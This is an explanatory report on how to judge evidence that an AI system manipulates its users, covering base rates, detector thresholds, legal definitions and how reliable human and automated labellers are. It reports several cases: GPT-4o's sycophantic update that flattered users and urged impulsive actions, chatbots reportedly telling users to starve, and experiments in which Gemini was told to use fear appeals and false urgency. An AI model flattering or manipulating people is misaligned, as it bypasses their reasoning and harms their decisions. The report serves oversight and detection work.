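# When to raise an alarm that an AI system manipulates its users: weighing missed manipulation against false accusation

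## What a manipulation alarm is and the two ways it can be wrong

A manipulation alarm is a finding that an AI system may be manipulating its users and that somebody should respond. It can come from the system's deployer (the organisation that offers it to users and can observe its conversations), an auditor, a regulator, or someone with no official role. One mistake is to raise an alarm about a harmless system, which damages a useful product and a company that did nothing wrong. The other is to stay silent about a manipulative system, which leaves its users exposed, often without their knowing it. Anyone who decides how much evidence should trigger an alarm is also choosing, intentionally or not, how many mistakes of each kind to accept.

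Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. Rational persuasion gives the person reasons and evidence and lets them judge. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to move some savings from a steady fund into a riskier one. The assistant might reply: "The riskier fund has earned about two percentage points more a year over the past decade, but it lost a third of its value in one of those years. If you won't need the money for ten years, I'd move some of it." Or it might reply: "People who are serious about their future have already moved. You told me you always freeze on decisions like this, so don't trust that hesitation now. The offer closes tonight." Both replies recommend the same thing, which may be good advice. But the user can check the claims in the first reply, while the second relies on conformity, self-doubt and an invented deadline.

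The definition of manipulation is less settled than the example suggests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding. That fits the invented deadline, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) points out that the target of a guilt trip or constant nagging usually knows what is going on. Widening the definition to all non-rational influence would make it too broad, since it would then include graphic warnings about smoking. Philosophers have variously treated manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, but no account covers every case that people ordinarily call manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, requires that the manipulator deliberately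 circumvent the target's reasoning. Someone who reads transcripts cannot observe what a language model intends, if it intends anything, so it is better to leave intent out of a definition used for monitoring. Statutes have their own definitions. Because definitions differ, two careful reviewers can disagree about whether a transcript shows manipulation even when no detector has made an error.

### Flags, alarms and what follows them

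A detector, often a second language model that reads the transcripts, flags a single reply or conversation as possibly manipulative. An alarm is a claim about the whole system, and it needs more evidence than a single flag.

The DeepMind study shows part of the reason. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, argue one side of a policy question with members of the public, and counted the replies that contained any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. When they instructed the model to use the cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it only the hidden goal of persuading and told it not to deceive, the share was 8.8%. Yet on these policy questions the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. (On finance and health, where the team did not count cues, the instructed version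 did better on some measures.) So far, flags based on such cues are a poor guide to how a model's replies affect people.

Real accusations often move quickly from particular conversations to the whole system. Kentucky's attorney general is suing Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over products that the state says encourage suicide, self-injury and "psychological manipulation". The unredacted complaint, which the state filed in October 2026, cites chats including one in which a bot advised a user to starve. *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*, a syndicated report published by NDTV, notes that it is unclear what led to those chats. They are alarming however they are read, but a handful of transcripts cannot show how often the product behaves like this or with whom, and a charge against the whole product depends on both.

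An alarm is also distinct from the response to it, which may be an investigation or a sanction. An investigation gathers more evidence without declaring the deployer at fault, while a sanction penalises or restricts the deployer, for example through a fine or forced withdrawal. In September 2025 the US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, using a power meant for studies with no "specific law enforcement purpose". A year later it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over risks to consumers in general. According to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026), that investigation had reportedly been under way for months, and the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. Engadget's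 *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported subpoenas later in October, the day after eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law. Such a lawsuit goes beyond investigation because it declares the deployer at fault and asks a court for a sanction.

Investigations can also harm the accused. When a coalition of states began examining ChatGPT in June 2026, The Tech Portal's *OpenAI faces scrutiny from 42 states over ChatGPT's impact on users* (2026) noted that the probe could worry investors as OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

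### Four outcomes, and the arithmetic behind them

An invented example lets us count the errors. A company runs a general-purpose assistant that holds one million conversations a day, and it is about to put out a new release. We assume that, before seeing any evidence, there is a 5% chance the release manipulates users. Nobody has a long enough record of releases to measure the real rate. OpenAI, which has published one of the fuller accounts of a release gone wrong, counted only five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year.

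Of 1,000 releases in the same position, on average 50 manipulate users and 950 do not. Suppose the company's test raises an alarm for 80% of the manipulative releases and, by mistake, for 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Release manipulates users (50) | Release is harmless (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | True alarm: 40 | False accusation: 95 |
| No alarm | Missed manipulation: 10 | Correct silence: 855 |

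The 5% is the base rate, which is how common manipulation is before any evidence about the case at hand. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the test flags, here 95 out of 950, or 10%. Only 40 of the 135 alarms in the table are true, about 30%, though people often take a 10% false positive rate to mean that an alarm is 90% likely to be right. Harmless releases are so much more common that the 10% flagged by mistake outnumber the manipulative releases caught, even though the test catches most of those.

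The likelihood ratio gives the same answer faster. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system manipulates than if it does not. For this alarm, it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 8 to 19, which is a chance of 8 in 27, or about 30%. The alarm raises the chance of manipulation about sixfold, but the release is still more likely harmless than not. That might well justify a closer look, but it would be a poor basis for a fine.

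The same calculation gives a worse result for single conversations, where the base rate is lower. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that an exchange could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe form, a potential to distort the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. This differs from manipulation, because some of the users were asking the assistant to decide for them, and the study measured potential rather than proven harm. As a rough guide to scale, suppose that one in a thousand of the invented assistant's million daily conversations is manipulative, and that a detector catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Each day it flags 800 manipulative conversations and 9,990 harmless ones. A release that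 never manipulated anybody would still get about 10,000 flags a day, so a large number of flags is not evidence against a release until someone knows how many false ones to expect.

Missed manipulation is easier to find in real cases than false accusation. The nearest well-documented case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on the definition, but OpenAI clearly failed to raise an alarm. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI launched the update, finished the rollout on a Friday and began a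 full rollback on the Monday. False accusations are probably documented less often, because a company that withdraws a release on suspicion has little reason to prove afterwards that it was harmless.

### Why moving the threshold is not enough

Most tests produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, which is the score at which the alarm goes off. The table below uses invented rates to show the results for the same 1,000 releases with one test at three thresholds, and then with a better test.

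| Test and threshold | Manipulative releases caught | Harmless releases accused | True alarms | Missed | False accusations | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same test, low threshold | 96% | 36% | 48 | 2 | 342 | 12% |
| Same test, middle threshold | 80% | 10% | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| Same test, high threshold | 50% | 2% | 25 | 25 | 19 | 57% |
| Better test | 80% | 2% | 40 | 10 | 19 | 68% |

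Raising the threshold from the low setting to the high one prevents 323 false accusations but misses 23 more manipulative releases. No threshold reduces both kinds of error, because the scores of harmless and manipulative releases overlap, and any threshold within the overlap misclassifies some of each. Whether 323 false accusations are worse than 23 missed cases depends on their consequences, which the test does not measure.

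The better test cuts false accusations from 95 to 19 without missing any more cases. For yes-or-no diagnoses in any field, Swets, Dawes and Monahan's *Better Decisions through Science* distinguishes making the test more accurate from choosing a threshold whose mix of errors does less damage. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review that covers security screening among other topics, adds the base rate as a third factor that determines how often each error occurs. Of the three, an official can quickly change only the threshold.

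An appendix to the polygraph review, from the National Academies Press, scores the accuracy of tests on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. If the threshold catches half of the true cases, a test that scores 0.80 produces about three times as many false positives for each true positive as a test that scores 0.90, and a test that scores 0.70 produces about six times as many. Those ratios hold at any base rate. For an AI system, a deployer can also get better evidence by collecting more of it. A deployer with a million conversations a day can keep monitoring them, provided that it corrects for checking the results repeatedly, which it can do with e-values, a measure of accumulating evidence.

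### Who raises alarms, and why it matters who

The deployer sees the most because it holds the transcripts, knows what changed between releases and can run trials of one version against another. But it seldom learns what a user did after closing the chat, which is why Sharma and colleagues could measure mostly the potential for distortion. It has an incentive to catch a bad release early, to spare users and avoid a scandal, but raising an alarm against its own product means losing a launch and may give evidence to anyone who later sues. The signals it most naturally watches, such as user ratings, can also mislead it. In Sharma and colleagues' study, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and OpenAI suspects that training on such ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

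Outside auditors could in principle correct for this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information, and that those that go deeper concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception. Developers choose whether to give assessors access, and they largely set the contract terms. An assessor who wants access to the next model therefore has a reason to soften its report on the current one. When the developer also pays for the assessment, Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of rubber-stamping. They discuss payment by insurers or from a pool run by a regulator, but find too little evidence to recommend either.

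Regulators see little until they open an inquiry, but then they can compel answers. The states investigating ChatGPT have demanded internal records on how OpenAI keeps users engaged and how its models behave in conversation, and reportedly have a particular interest in sycophancy. OpenAI told ConsumerAffairs that it would engage constructively (*States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*). Regulators probably open inquiries readily, because an attorney general who overlooks a scandal has to answer for it in public, while an inquiry that finds nothing usually does the attorney general little harm. Lawsuits are probably rarer, since a court can throw them out.

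Users see only their own conversations, and a person whose reasoning has been impaired is badly placed to report it. Users notice open cruelty. The Kentucky filing, for example, includes a March 2025 email in which a user told Character.AI's help centre that a chatbot had turned aggressive. The thumbs-up figures suggest that users are less likely to notice flattery. Complaints will therefore tend to over-represent crude cases and miss pleasant ones.

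Rivals see the same evidence as the public, and they gain from an accusation whether or not it is true. On January 20, 2026, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the competing chatbot Grok, told followers not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT. He was reposting a claim that linked ChatGPT to several deaths. Pulse Nigeria's *'Don’t Let Your Loved Ones Use ChatGPT,’ Elon Tells Users* described the claim as unverified by independent investigations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied by bringing up fatal crashes involving the Autopilot system of Tesla, another Musk company.

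A rival may still be right despite all this, but its accusation is weaker evidence, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. Suppose a rival would attack the invented assistant's new release with a probability of 60% if it manipulates users and 50% if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the accusation raises the chance of manipulation from 5% to about 6%. Suppose the deployer's own safety team, which has strong reasons to hold back, would raise an alarm against 30% of manipulative releases and 1% of harmless ones. Its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises the same 5% to 61%. The team's silence is much weaker evidence because it would also stay silent about 70% of manipulative releases, so silence lowers the chance only from 5% to about 3.6%.

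## Stating what the accusation claims

The calculations so far have assumed agreement about which releases manipulate users. But people who accuse an AI system of manipulation may mean that it uses manipulative techniques, that it changes what users believe or do, or that it harms them. A system can do one of these without the others. Until the accuser says which one they mean, nobody can work out how often a detector is wrong.

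Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector raises alarms about 100 of 1,000 releases and an exhaustive audit later determines the truth about all 1,000. The table counts the detector's mistakes under three readings of the alarm, each stricter than the one above it.

| What the alarm means | Releases it is true of | True alarms | False accusations | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
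| The release uses manipulative techniques | 100 | 70 | 30 | 3.3% |
| It uses them, and they change what users believe or do | 40 | 30 | 70 | 7.3% |
| It uses them, they change what users believe or do, and the change does serious harm | 12 | 10 | 90 | 9.1% |

The same 100 alarms appear in every row. Of these, 30 are false accusations if an alarm means only that a release uses manipulative techniques, and 90 are false if it means that the release seriously harms people by manipulating them. Using the first meaning, a vendor could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of about 3%. A regulator who took that as the rate of wrongly accusing products of serious harm would underestimate the rate by a factor of almost three.

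### What each charge needs, and what else could explain the evidence

An accusation that an AI used a manipulative technique is about its replies, so the main evidence is transcripts. The innocent explanation is that the words were justified. Akbulut and colleagues, whose DeepMind study counted manipulative cues, define an appeal to fear as exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones. A warning that a mole might be cancerous is frightening, but whether it is exaggerated depends on the mole. In the savings example, "The offer closes tonight" is manipulative because the deadline is invented, and a reviewer with only the transcript may not know that. The reviewer also needs to know what the user asked for, since a novelist may want a manipulative character and a sales trainer may want examples of pressure.

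Some manipulative cues appear even when a system has no persuasive goal. In simulated conversations, the DeepMind team told a model only to help the other party reach a decision, and an automated judge, which makes errors of its own, still found cues in 1.9% of the model's replies. An accusation that a system uses manipulative techniques therefore needs to state how often the cues appear and give another rate for comparison.

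To support a claim that an AI system changes what users believe or do, the accuser has to compare their beliefs and actions with what they would have been without the system. Comparing the same users before and after they use it is weak evidence, since the news may have changed in the meantime and people often open a chat because they are already thinking of changing their minds. Randomly assigning people to the system or an alternative deals with both problems, but it does not rule out that the system changed people's minds by giving them good reasons.

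To accuse a system of harm is to claim that someone was injured and that the system caused the injury. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in trouble, and among many users, some crises will coincide with chatbot use by chance. If a product has ten million users, and one person in a thousand would have a mental-health crisis in a given month anyway, then 10,000 users will have one that month even if the product has no effect. Honest advice can also lead to a bad outcome. The user who moved savings into the riskier fund after hearing that it once lost a third of its value may still lose a third of the money.

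Manipulation, as defined earlier, is influence that *works* by bypassing or impairing reasoning. To prove it, the accuser has to show that the system used a technique, that there was an effect, and that the technique caused the effect. The most direct test randomly assigns people to see either a reply that contains the technique or the same reply without it. If just as many people move their money when "The offer closes tonight" is removed, something else in the reply caused the effect.

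### How honest correction produces belief drift

Belief drift is a shift in users' average belief, in one direction, after they use a system. It is tempting to monitor because it sounds incriminating and a deployer can measure it with a simple survey.

Suppose 1,000 people use the invented assistant, and 600 of them believe that antibiotics cure colds. They ask about it, and the assistant tells them that viruses cause colds while antibiotics act on bacteria. Two hundred of the 600 change their minds, and none of the other 400 adopts the false belief, so the share who are wrong falls from 60% to 40%. All the changes are in the same direction, and any sensible statistical test would show strong drift. But there is no manipulation, because the assistant gives a correct reason and the users accept it.

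This drift may not be even weak evidence of manipulation. An assistant that frightened people out of the same belief might also cut the share who hold it from 60% to 40%. If manipulative and honest assistants produce falls of this size equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a 5% chance of manipulation stays at 5%. Zero drift would not be a good result here, since the assistant would have left 600 people wrong about antibiotics.

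The suspicion of drift rests on a sound idea. Someone who is 60% confident of a claim, and who weighs evidence well, cannot expect honest evidence to lower that confidence on average. If they did, they should have lowered it already. Across many such people and many questions, rises and falls in confidence should roughly cancel out, so a steady push in one direction would need explaining. But this argument assumes that people's confidence was about right to begin with. If most people start out wrong, honest evidence will predictably move them towards the truth.

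Average drift can also miss manipulation. Suppose half the users rate their agreement with a claim at 60 out of 100, and the other half rate it at 40. An assistant that flatters everybody's existing opinion might move the groups to 80 and 20. The average would stay at 50 even though both groups had become more extreme for no good reason.

A better check uses several questions on which accurate answers would move users' opinions in different directions. If users overrate one fund and underrate another, honest answers should lower their opinion of the first and raise their opinion of the second. An assistant that promotes whichever fund pays its owner a commission will raise opinions of that fund whether users overrate or underrate it. The check cannot be used on the many questions that have no established right answer, such as whom to vote for. A system that moves users towards the truth may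 still use manipulative techniques, because it can shame or frighten people into believing something true.

### What the persuasion experiments found

Experiments have found that conversations consisting mostly of facts can cause large one-way drift. In a 2024 *Science* study, Thomas Costello and two colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argue against it over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the fall lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% true. A monitor that measured only drift would have raised an alarm about one of the better-documented cases of an AI system correcting false beliefs.

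Two larger studies, both published in December 2025, complicate this picture. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *Science*, tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Hause Lin and colleagues, in *Nature*, had models argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the main result of both studies is that the models persuaded people with facts and evidence. In Hackenburg's study, how rich the replies were in facts mattered more than whether they were tailored to the individual or came from a bigger model.

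But the models' factual claims were not always accurate. Hackenburg's team found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In Lin's study, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones.

A reply full of statistics can look like rational persuasion and still mislead, so honest correction is a good explanation for drift only if somebody has checked the claims. A claim found to be false may still be an error rather than a manipulation technique. An accuser who wants false statements to count as manipulation should say so in the charge and specify whether that includes ordinary mistakes.

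### The DeepMind study in full

The DeepMind study is especially useful because it measured technique and effect separately. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first indicated on a scale from 0 to 100 whether they supported a policy, how they would split a hypothetical sum between a safe and a risky fund, or which of two food supplements they preferred. About a third then read one-sided information cards. The others chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for an assigned side.

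Half of the chat group talked to the version told to use manipulative cues, and the other half to the version with only the hidden goal. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy experiments, for example, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious, which the researchers explained at the end.

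A belief "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint to the side the AI or the cards argued for. It "strengthened" if the person started out neutral or already leaning that way and moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. These percentages come from the study's counts. An asterisk marks where the two AI versions differed significantly.

| Outcome | Cards | AI not told to use cues | AI told to use cues |
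|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49%* |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59%* |
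| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Telling the model to use the cues made a significant difference to three of the twelve outcomes, all of them beliefs rather than actions. It made no significant difference on policy, although the share of replies with a cue more than tripled. For flipped beliefs, the model's advantage over the cards grew from about 14 percentage points to about 18. It should have grown much more if the cues had caused it, so most of it must have come from something else, such as the arguments or the back-and-forth of a conversation.

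The cues may still have been harmful. With about 500 people in each group, the gap between 46% and 49% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the cues might have added nothing or nearly ten points. The health results also point the other way, since the instruction to manipulate raised the share of flipped beliefs from 41% to 55%, the largest difference between the two versions. Nobody counted cues in those conversations, so it is unclear whether the cues caused the increase or the instruction made the model more forceful in general. Participants found the uninstructed health version repetitive and not very helpful, which may partly explain why it did worse than the cards.

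Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less movement towards the model's side, while disparaging another group and casting doubt on the user's sources of information were associated with more. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. A model might also appeal to guilt more often when the user is already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain the appeals.

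An accuser who has counted manipulative cues therefore has evidence that the system uses manipulative techniques, but needs an experiment before claiming that those techniques changed users' minds. Likewise, evidence that users changed their minds doesn't establish that manipulation was the cause. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because manipulative cues, legitimate arguments or both might have changed a participant's mind. Asking users would not have helped much, since participants in the policy experiments rated the two versions almost equally helpful, at 4.24 and 4.25 out of 5.

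Accusing an AI system of using manipulative techniques can be serious even without a claim that they worked. Akbulut and colleagues treat an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning as a wrong even if it fails, just as most people object to being lied to even when they see through the lie. But it is a mistake to describe failed attempts as if they had worked.

The accuser should also state which users the charge covers. Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and results in finance were a poor guide to results in health, so a finding about British investors is weak evidence about Indian patients.

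### What the law would have to establish

Legal definitions combine these charges in different ways, so the same evidence may be enough under one law and inadequate under another.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems in Article 5(1)(a). Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which explains the provision alongside the European Commission's guidelines, lists four conditions that must all hold:

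- Somebody places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair the ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

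The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm. The prohibition therefore combines all three charges, and doubt about any part makes the whole accusation less likely to be true. Suppose an investigator is 80% sure of the technique and then, taking each earlier step as given, 80% sure of the distortion, of the harm and of the causal link. The chance that the whole charge is true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

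Some parts are easier to prove than they look, because the provider need not have intended to manipulate anyone and harm need only be likely. But the guidelines allow a system to persuade by appealing to emotion if it is transparent and its information is accurate. They also exclude from the prohibition misleading statements that result from hallucination (a model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact), if the provider has warned users about it. The antibiotics example falls well outside the prohibition.

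The guidelines' criteria for harm are its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of those affected. Harm is especially hard to establish by experiment because researchers cannot ethically inflict serious harm on volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues give this as one reason for measuring smaller effects, such as what people did with a bonus of about a dollar. Such a study can help show that the conditions on technique and distortion are met, but an investigator has to find evidence of significant harm elsewhere.

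In the United States, the FTC has proposed a different kind of charge. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed in July, would apply the existing federal ban on deceptive business practices to companies that steer a model's output towards goals that users did not ask for and would not expect. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) referred to companies "manipulating the behavior of their AI systems". Here a company is accused of manipulating the model and wronging users by not telling them.

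Under this theory, an accuser would not have to find a manipulative technique in the replies. A chatbot that gave sound, checkable reasons for buying its owner's products could still be deceptive if users reasonably believed it was neutral. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company could avoid liability by disclosing the model's aims prominently enough to change what users expect, and that a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. Hallucinations would not count as deception, although misleading users about how common they are might.

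The innocent explanation for steering is that developers cannot make a useful model without choosing how it should behave. Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), make this argument and conclude that there is no unaltered version to compare a model with. They asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, mainly on free-speech grounds. Their objection is stronger because the proposal's examples of hidden goals, such as correcting "historical injustices" in the facts, come largely from one side of American politics.

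Bilal Sayyed, a former FTC official, made a narrower complaint in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). He accepted that AI companies are not exempt from deception law and that small print does not cure a misleading impression. But the FTC had relied on a figure that users accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. Sayyed pointed out that this figure shows that people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about how companies train the models. He wanted surveys or similar evidence of what users expect, and would limit the charge to things an investigator can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to. That seems right to me as a matter of evidence, whatever one thinks of the policy, because anyone who claims that users' expectations were broken needs to show what users expected.

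The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, noted that both false positives and false negatives in enforcement can cause harm, and that major providers already warn users about inaccurate output. Supporters of the FTC's proposed policy statement mostly wanted it to go further. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a foreign-policy think tank, called it an important step in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) and asked the FTC to cover undisclosed reliance on hostile states' media. CyberScoop reported more than 300 comments, most of them critical. Much of the opposition is to the proposal's claim that federal law can override conflicting state AI laws. On November 29, 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described the policy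 statement as proposed.

Washington State's HB 2225, a law on companion chatbots that takes effect in January 2027, comes closest to defining manipulation by technique alone. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that draw minors into an emotional relationship with a chatbot or prolong one. Examples include simulating distress when a young user wants to leave and urging the user to come back for companionship. An accuser can look for these techniques in transcripts without measuring anyone's beliefs. The context may still provide an innocent explanation, since a chatbot that asks a worried teenager to check in tomorrow may be following sensible advice. Because the law requires reasonable measures, one bad transcript does not prove that an operator broke it.

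### Writing a charge that evidence could refute

"This assistant manipulates its users" is a poor charge because almost any finding is compatible with it. If the transcripts look clean, the manipulation may be subtle, and if users' beliefs have not changed, it may have worked on only a few of them. In a good charge, the accuser specifies in advance which results would show it to be wrong. The template below uses the savings example, with invented figures.

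| Part of the charge | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Product, version and dates | The September release of the assistant, during its first 30 days |
| Users | Who, where and on what subject | Adults in the UK asking about their savings |
| Technique | Observable conduct, with a minimum rate | It states a deadline that does not exist in at least 2% of these conversations |
| Comparison | What the rate or effect is measured against | The previous release, at 0.1%; for effect, the same replies without the deadline |
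| Effect, if alleged | The outcome, its direction and its minimum size | The deadline makes people put at least 5 percentage points more into the riskier fund |
| Harm, if alleged | The injury and the route to it | Users lose money they had said they would need within a year, because they moved it to meet the deadline |
| Innocent explanation | The best rival account, and how to test it | The deadlines were real; check them against the funds' published terms |
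| Refutation | The result that would end the charge | A rate clearly below 2%, or an effect clearly below 5 points |

If the charge is true, reviewers who check a random sample of 5,000 of these conversations should find about 100 or more invented deadlines. If they find 30, the charge of technique fails as stated, however bad those 30 replies are. The accuser can make a new charge with a lower rate, but should test it on new conversations, because the old ones can't disprove a charge written to fit them.

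The charge of effect needs an experiment, which can use hypothetical money, as DeepMind's did. If the invented deadlines appear as often as alleged but removing them doesn't change what people choose, the accuser can keep the charge of technique but should drop the charge of effect. To rely on the EU prohibition, the accuser would then have to show that the system's objective was to distort behaviour and that significant harm was still reasonably likely.

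## Measuring how often detectors are wrong

The charge about invented deadlines relied on reviewers who always recognise an invented deadline. A deployer with a million conversations a day has to leave most of the reading to an automated detector, and both detectors and reviewers make mistakes. To measure the detector's mistakes, the deployer asks people to label a set of conversations, runs the detector on the same set and compares the results.

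Accuracy is the share of cases that a detector labels correctly. It means little when manipulation is rare. If one conversation in a thousand is manipulative, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Recall is the share of manipulative cases that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Precision falls as manipulation becomes rarer, so a detector with high precision on a test set full of manipulation may have low precision in everyday use. Recall and the false positive rate (the share of non-manipulative cases that the detector flags) change less between testing and everyday use, provided that the test cases resemble the real ones.

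### DeepMind's test of its judge

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model as a judge to count manipulative cues, and tested it on two sets of replies. One, the clear set, contained obvious examples of replies with and without each of the eight cues, labelled by two to five professors who study manipulation and persuasion. On this set, the judge had an accuracy of 94.8%, a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 93.8%.

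If we treat the set as a single pool, those three figures imply a false positive rate of about 4.6%. An accuracy of 94.8% means 52 errors in every 1,000 labels. Given the judge's precision and recall, that many errors implies that about 386 of the 1,000 cases contain the cue. The judge catches 362 of them, misses 24, and wrongly flags 28 of the other 614.

The hard set contained up to 100 replies per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it had many borderline cases and no obviously harmless ones. Two people labelled each reply using written definitions. Against their labels, the updated judge's accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing, and its precision was 69.9%.

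Neither set is representative of everyday conversations, because the clear set leaves out borderline cases and the hard set leaves out the easy ones that make up most real traffic. The hard set is also of little use for measuring missed manipulation, because it contains only cases that the earlier judge had flagged.

Some researchers avoid hand-labelling by instructing a model to manipulate at set points and treating the instructions as the correct labels. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), human coders checked such a script for dark patterns (manipulative design tricks). They confirmed the intended trick in 88% of the turns scripted to be manipulative and found one in 2% of the turns meant to be neutral. A perfect detector scored against this script would appear to miss 12% of the manipulation and have a false positive rate of 2%.

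### When the people who label disagree

People who label cases by hand often disagree about what is manipulative. Krippendorff's alpha measures their agreement after allowing for chance. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than that. Two raters who each flag 10% of cases at random would, on average, disagree on 18% of them. If two real raters flag cases at the same rate but disagree on only 9%, alpha is 0.5.

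When experts labelled a few replies from DeepMind's hard set, their agreement (alpha) was 0.15 with the judge and -0.046 with laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge applies a more stable, if conservative, idea of the cues than laypeople do. They may be right, but 0.15 is not far above chance, so there was hardly a common standard for assessing the judge on replies like these. Agreement would presumably be higher on an ordinary mix of conversations.

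Annotators have also disagreed in other studies. In *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), people compared AI replies and picked the most and least manipulative. Pairs of annotators agreed 59% of the time, compared with about 60% expected by chance. Training may help. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained raters reached an alpha of 0.61 on a five-point scale. They gave the same score to only six of 17 conversations, but alpha counts near misses as partial agreement.

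Some of this disagreement is about definitions. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents influencing one another, the automated scorer counted it as manipulation when an agent reframed a finding. Annotators rejected around a third of the cases the scorer labelled as manipulation, social engineering or commitment (holding someone to an earlier statement), compared with about a fifth for other techniques.

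Raters agree much more about concrete behaviour, which is another reason to accuse a system of stating false deadlines rather than of being manipulative. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a panel of three language models judged whether an AI doctor had given in to a simulated patient's request. The panel's agreement with two physicians was 0.957 and 0.936 on kappa, a similar chance-corrected scale. But the panel never used the label "avoidance", which the physicians applied to 5.3% and 10.5% of the 95 conversations, so a detector can perform very well on the main question and still miss a rarer category.

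Researchers often defend an automated judge by showing that it agrees with people more than people agree with one another. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o matched the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time, while the raters matched one another 75.2% of the time. But a majority vote is less erratic than a single rater, so it is easier to match. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares the judge with individual raters and still finds higher agreement, which it attributes to the model being more accurate. If the model is right 93% of the time and a person 84%, they should agree about 79% of the time, and two people about 73%. That explanation is plausible when the task is to spot which considerations a reply mentions, but when the task is to detect manipulation, a judge could also agree with people because both overlook pleasant flattery.

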